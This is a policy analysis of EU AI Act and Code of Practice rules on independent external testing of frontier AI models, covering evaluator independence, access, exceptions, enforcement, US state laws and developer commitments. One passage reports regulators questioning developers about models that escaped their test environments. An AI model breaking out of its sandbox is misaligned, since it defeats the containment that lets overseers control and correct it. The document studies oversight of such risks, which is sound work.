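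The Act is binding, but the Code is voluntary. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer can sign the Code or comply in another way. This matters for outside testing because the detailed requirement to use independent evaluators is in the Code. The Act's introductory text mentions both internal and independent external testing, as appropriate.

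The European Commission reads the law more strictly. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* traces the role of outside evaluators to Article 55 of the Act itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test those models (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A developer that hasn't signed the Code could dispute this, but it would still have to show that it had assessed the risks properly without outsiders.

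### Appendix 3.5 and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers that sign to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk, so an outside test by virologists does not satisfy it for cyberattacks. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

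The outside tests are part of the full assessment that a developer must complete before it puts the model on the EU market. Quick automatic tests during training don't have to meet the same standard. Appendix 3.5 doesn't require an outside test before the developer's own staff start using a model, although some of the accidents described above happened at that stage.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. If they need confidential material, they must agree to protect it. For testing teams in general, the Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds, such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test.

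**Independence.** The evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October, but its views may still change. An evaluator with other business ties to a developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic, can't yet be sure how it would score.

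**Access and time.** Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal states, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse what they ask the model. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. METR had half that for Claude Opus 5.5, and Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the 20 days are only an example, a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code. But a developer relying on one would need a good explanation, such as a narrow question and a test that was ready to run.

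A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must expect the new model to create no materially different route to harm, and the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

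This exception avoids a lot of repeated work, but whether outsiders are needed depends on the developer's own quick tests. If staff fail to get the best performance from the new model, it may qualify by mistake. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed a full assessment. This should stop a developer from stringing together small exemptions. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

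**The exception for a failed search.** A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early but can't appoint anyone qualified. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In its report to the AI Office, it must also justify having no outside evaluator or, if it did appoint one, explain its choice.

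The wording leaves a gap, because a search can fail even when there is no shortage of evaluators. A developer might offer too little money, demand control over publication, or expect a small non-profit to accept unlimited liability. The AI Office could ask to see the terms the developer offered, and a sensible developer would keep a record of them.

The first draft of the Code, as quoted by The Decoder, included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final text added the two exceptions and let the developer choose the evaluator. Evaluators can't stop a release, but the developer must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

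### Access after release

The Code has a separate rule for models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. The exception for similar models also applies to this rule, but the exception for a failed search does not.

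Developers also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is much stronger protection than most outside testers have had, but it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted.

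### How the Commission enforces the rules

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have a transition period for models that were on the market before August 2025.

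The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had replied and the office was analysing their answers.

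She also said that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that escaped their test environments. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and wanted to know how many had occurred and which had affected Europe. The Act may not cover all of them, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article from October, reports that legal experts therefore doubted that the Act applied. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model broke out and affected the EU market. At that point, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no fine.

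If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) distinguishes these experts from the evaluators a developer hires. A draft regulation from March 2026 would let the experts see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and give them every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission could also order the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the experts were testing.

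In principle, this is deeper access than any developer is known to have given an outside evaluator. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He objected that the draft didn't set a suitable length for an evaluation or require the Commission to publish even a summary of the results.

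The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute as a model. For now, the Commission will probably depend mostly on developers' reports and on evaluators chosen by the developers.

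### State laws in the United States

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes both provisions, and the table compares them with measures in New York and California.

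| Measure | What it involves | Testing or auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: published framework | Developers describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Disclosure about testing |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit | A third party checks compliance with the law's requirements | Auditing |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |
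| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors would enrol with the state | Rules for auditors |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | State-approved private bodies could certify models, which would help developers defend some lawsuits | Potentially both |

The California bills may have changed since their introduction, so a developer should check their current status and text.

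A developer could comply with the Illinois disclosure rule by describing a very limited use of outsiders, since the quoted wording doesn't set a minimum. The yearly audit may not correct this. If a company's framework promises outside tests only when the company considers them appropriate, and it runs none, the auditor may have no breach to report. The audit could still expose a company that promised a specific test and never ran it. Developers that want a meaningful audit should therefore make promises that an auditor can check.

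### What developers have promised

The safety frameworks of the three largest developers let each company decide whether to use outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's policy, evaluations take place "internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible".

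OpenAI's wording is slightly firmer than Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. OpenAI has said it will use a qualified outside evaluator if one is available and the work is feasible, whereas the other two companies could still decide that outside testing isn't appropriate. In practice, the difference is small because OpenAI also decides what is feasible. For example, it sets the release date, and a date that leaves three days for testing may make a good evaluation infeasible.

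All three companies have also accepted the stricter EU Code, Google DeepMind through its parent company's signature. They therefore need outside tests or a valid exception for a new top model they sell in Europe, whatever their own frameworks allow. A developer that releases the same model everywhere may in effect follow the European rule worldwide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code might shape global expectations in this way.

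Developers have also made joint promises. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international set of voluntary pledges from 2024, include external evaluations. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so a signatory whose outside assessments are narrow or late risks criticism rather than a fine. OpenAI has since linked its embedded-evaluator pilots to the accord.

### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

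A developer that allows plenty of time for outside testing may lose customers to rivals that don't. Under the Code's example periods, a search for an evaluator followed by a full test takes 40 business days, or eight weeks. A developer can start the search while it is still training the model, but the test has to wait for a nearly finished version. If every developer has to allow the same time, none loses customers by being careful. Voluntary commitments are also easier to weaken than laws. Anthropic, for example, loosened its own policy in February 2026.

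Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that they will be honest, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. A law that requires an outside evaluator but lets the developer pick a friendly one could give the public false confidence.

Opponents of a mandate also argue that too few qualified evaluators exist. A rough calculation suggests that whether there are enough depends on how many models the rule covers. If ten developers each release three top models a year, and each model needs a separate test for each of the four named risks, that makes 120 tests. If each test takes three people 20 business days, the total is 7,200 person-days, or about 33 people each working 220 days a year. A few hundred people already do this kind of work, though many are in government institutes or busy with other projects.

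The drafting experts wrote the Code on the assumption that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They warned that the Act's computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. With 200 models a year, the same calculation gives about 218 people, not counting the work of designing new tests or joining embedded teams. Releases also cluster, and a cyber specialist can't fill in for a virologist. A mandate therefore looks practical for the most capable models but not for every model above a fixed amount of computing.

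A mandate could also increase the supply, because an evaluator can hire and train people more confidently if it knows that developers will need them next year. To manage the shortage among the Commission's own experts, Uuk suggests letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they have no current ties to any developer. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. They would also have to wait a year after an appointment before working for a developer. Legislators could phase in rules for developers' evaluators in the same way.

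Box-ticking is a more lasting problem, because researchers still disagree about how to measure many of these risks. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI. A law that named particular tests might force developers to keep running them after they had stopped being informative about newer models, and evaluators might do only the minimum. Even the Code's 20 business days could become a target rather than a starting point.

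The Code partly avoids this by asking for "state-of-the-art" methods instead of listing tests. The drafting experts also recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The flexible wording gives some discretion back to the developer, but the developer has to explain its choices to an authority that can ask questions, test the model and impose fines, whereas under its own framework it can decide that an outside test isn't appropriate without explaining why to anyone. Compliance audits are more prone to box-ticking than model tests, since an auditor can confirm that every document exists without learning whether the model is dangerous.

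Legislators could reduce both problems by writing into law only the terms that developers have a reason to weaken. They could require an independent evaluator for each severe risk, a minimum level of access for evaluators, and a public explanation whenever a developer goes without an independent evaluator. Evaluators would still choose the tests and could replace them as models and methods changed.
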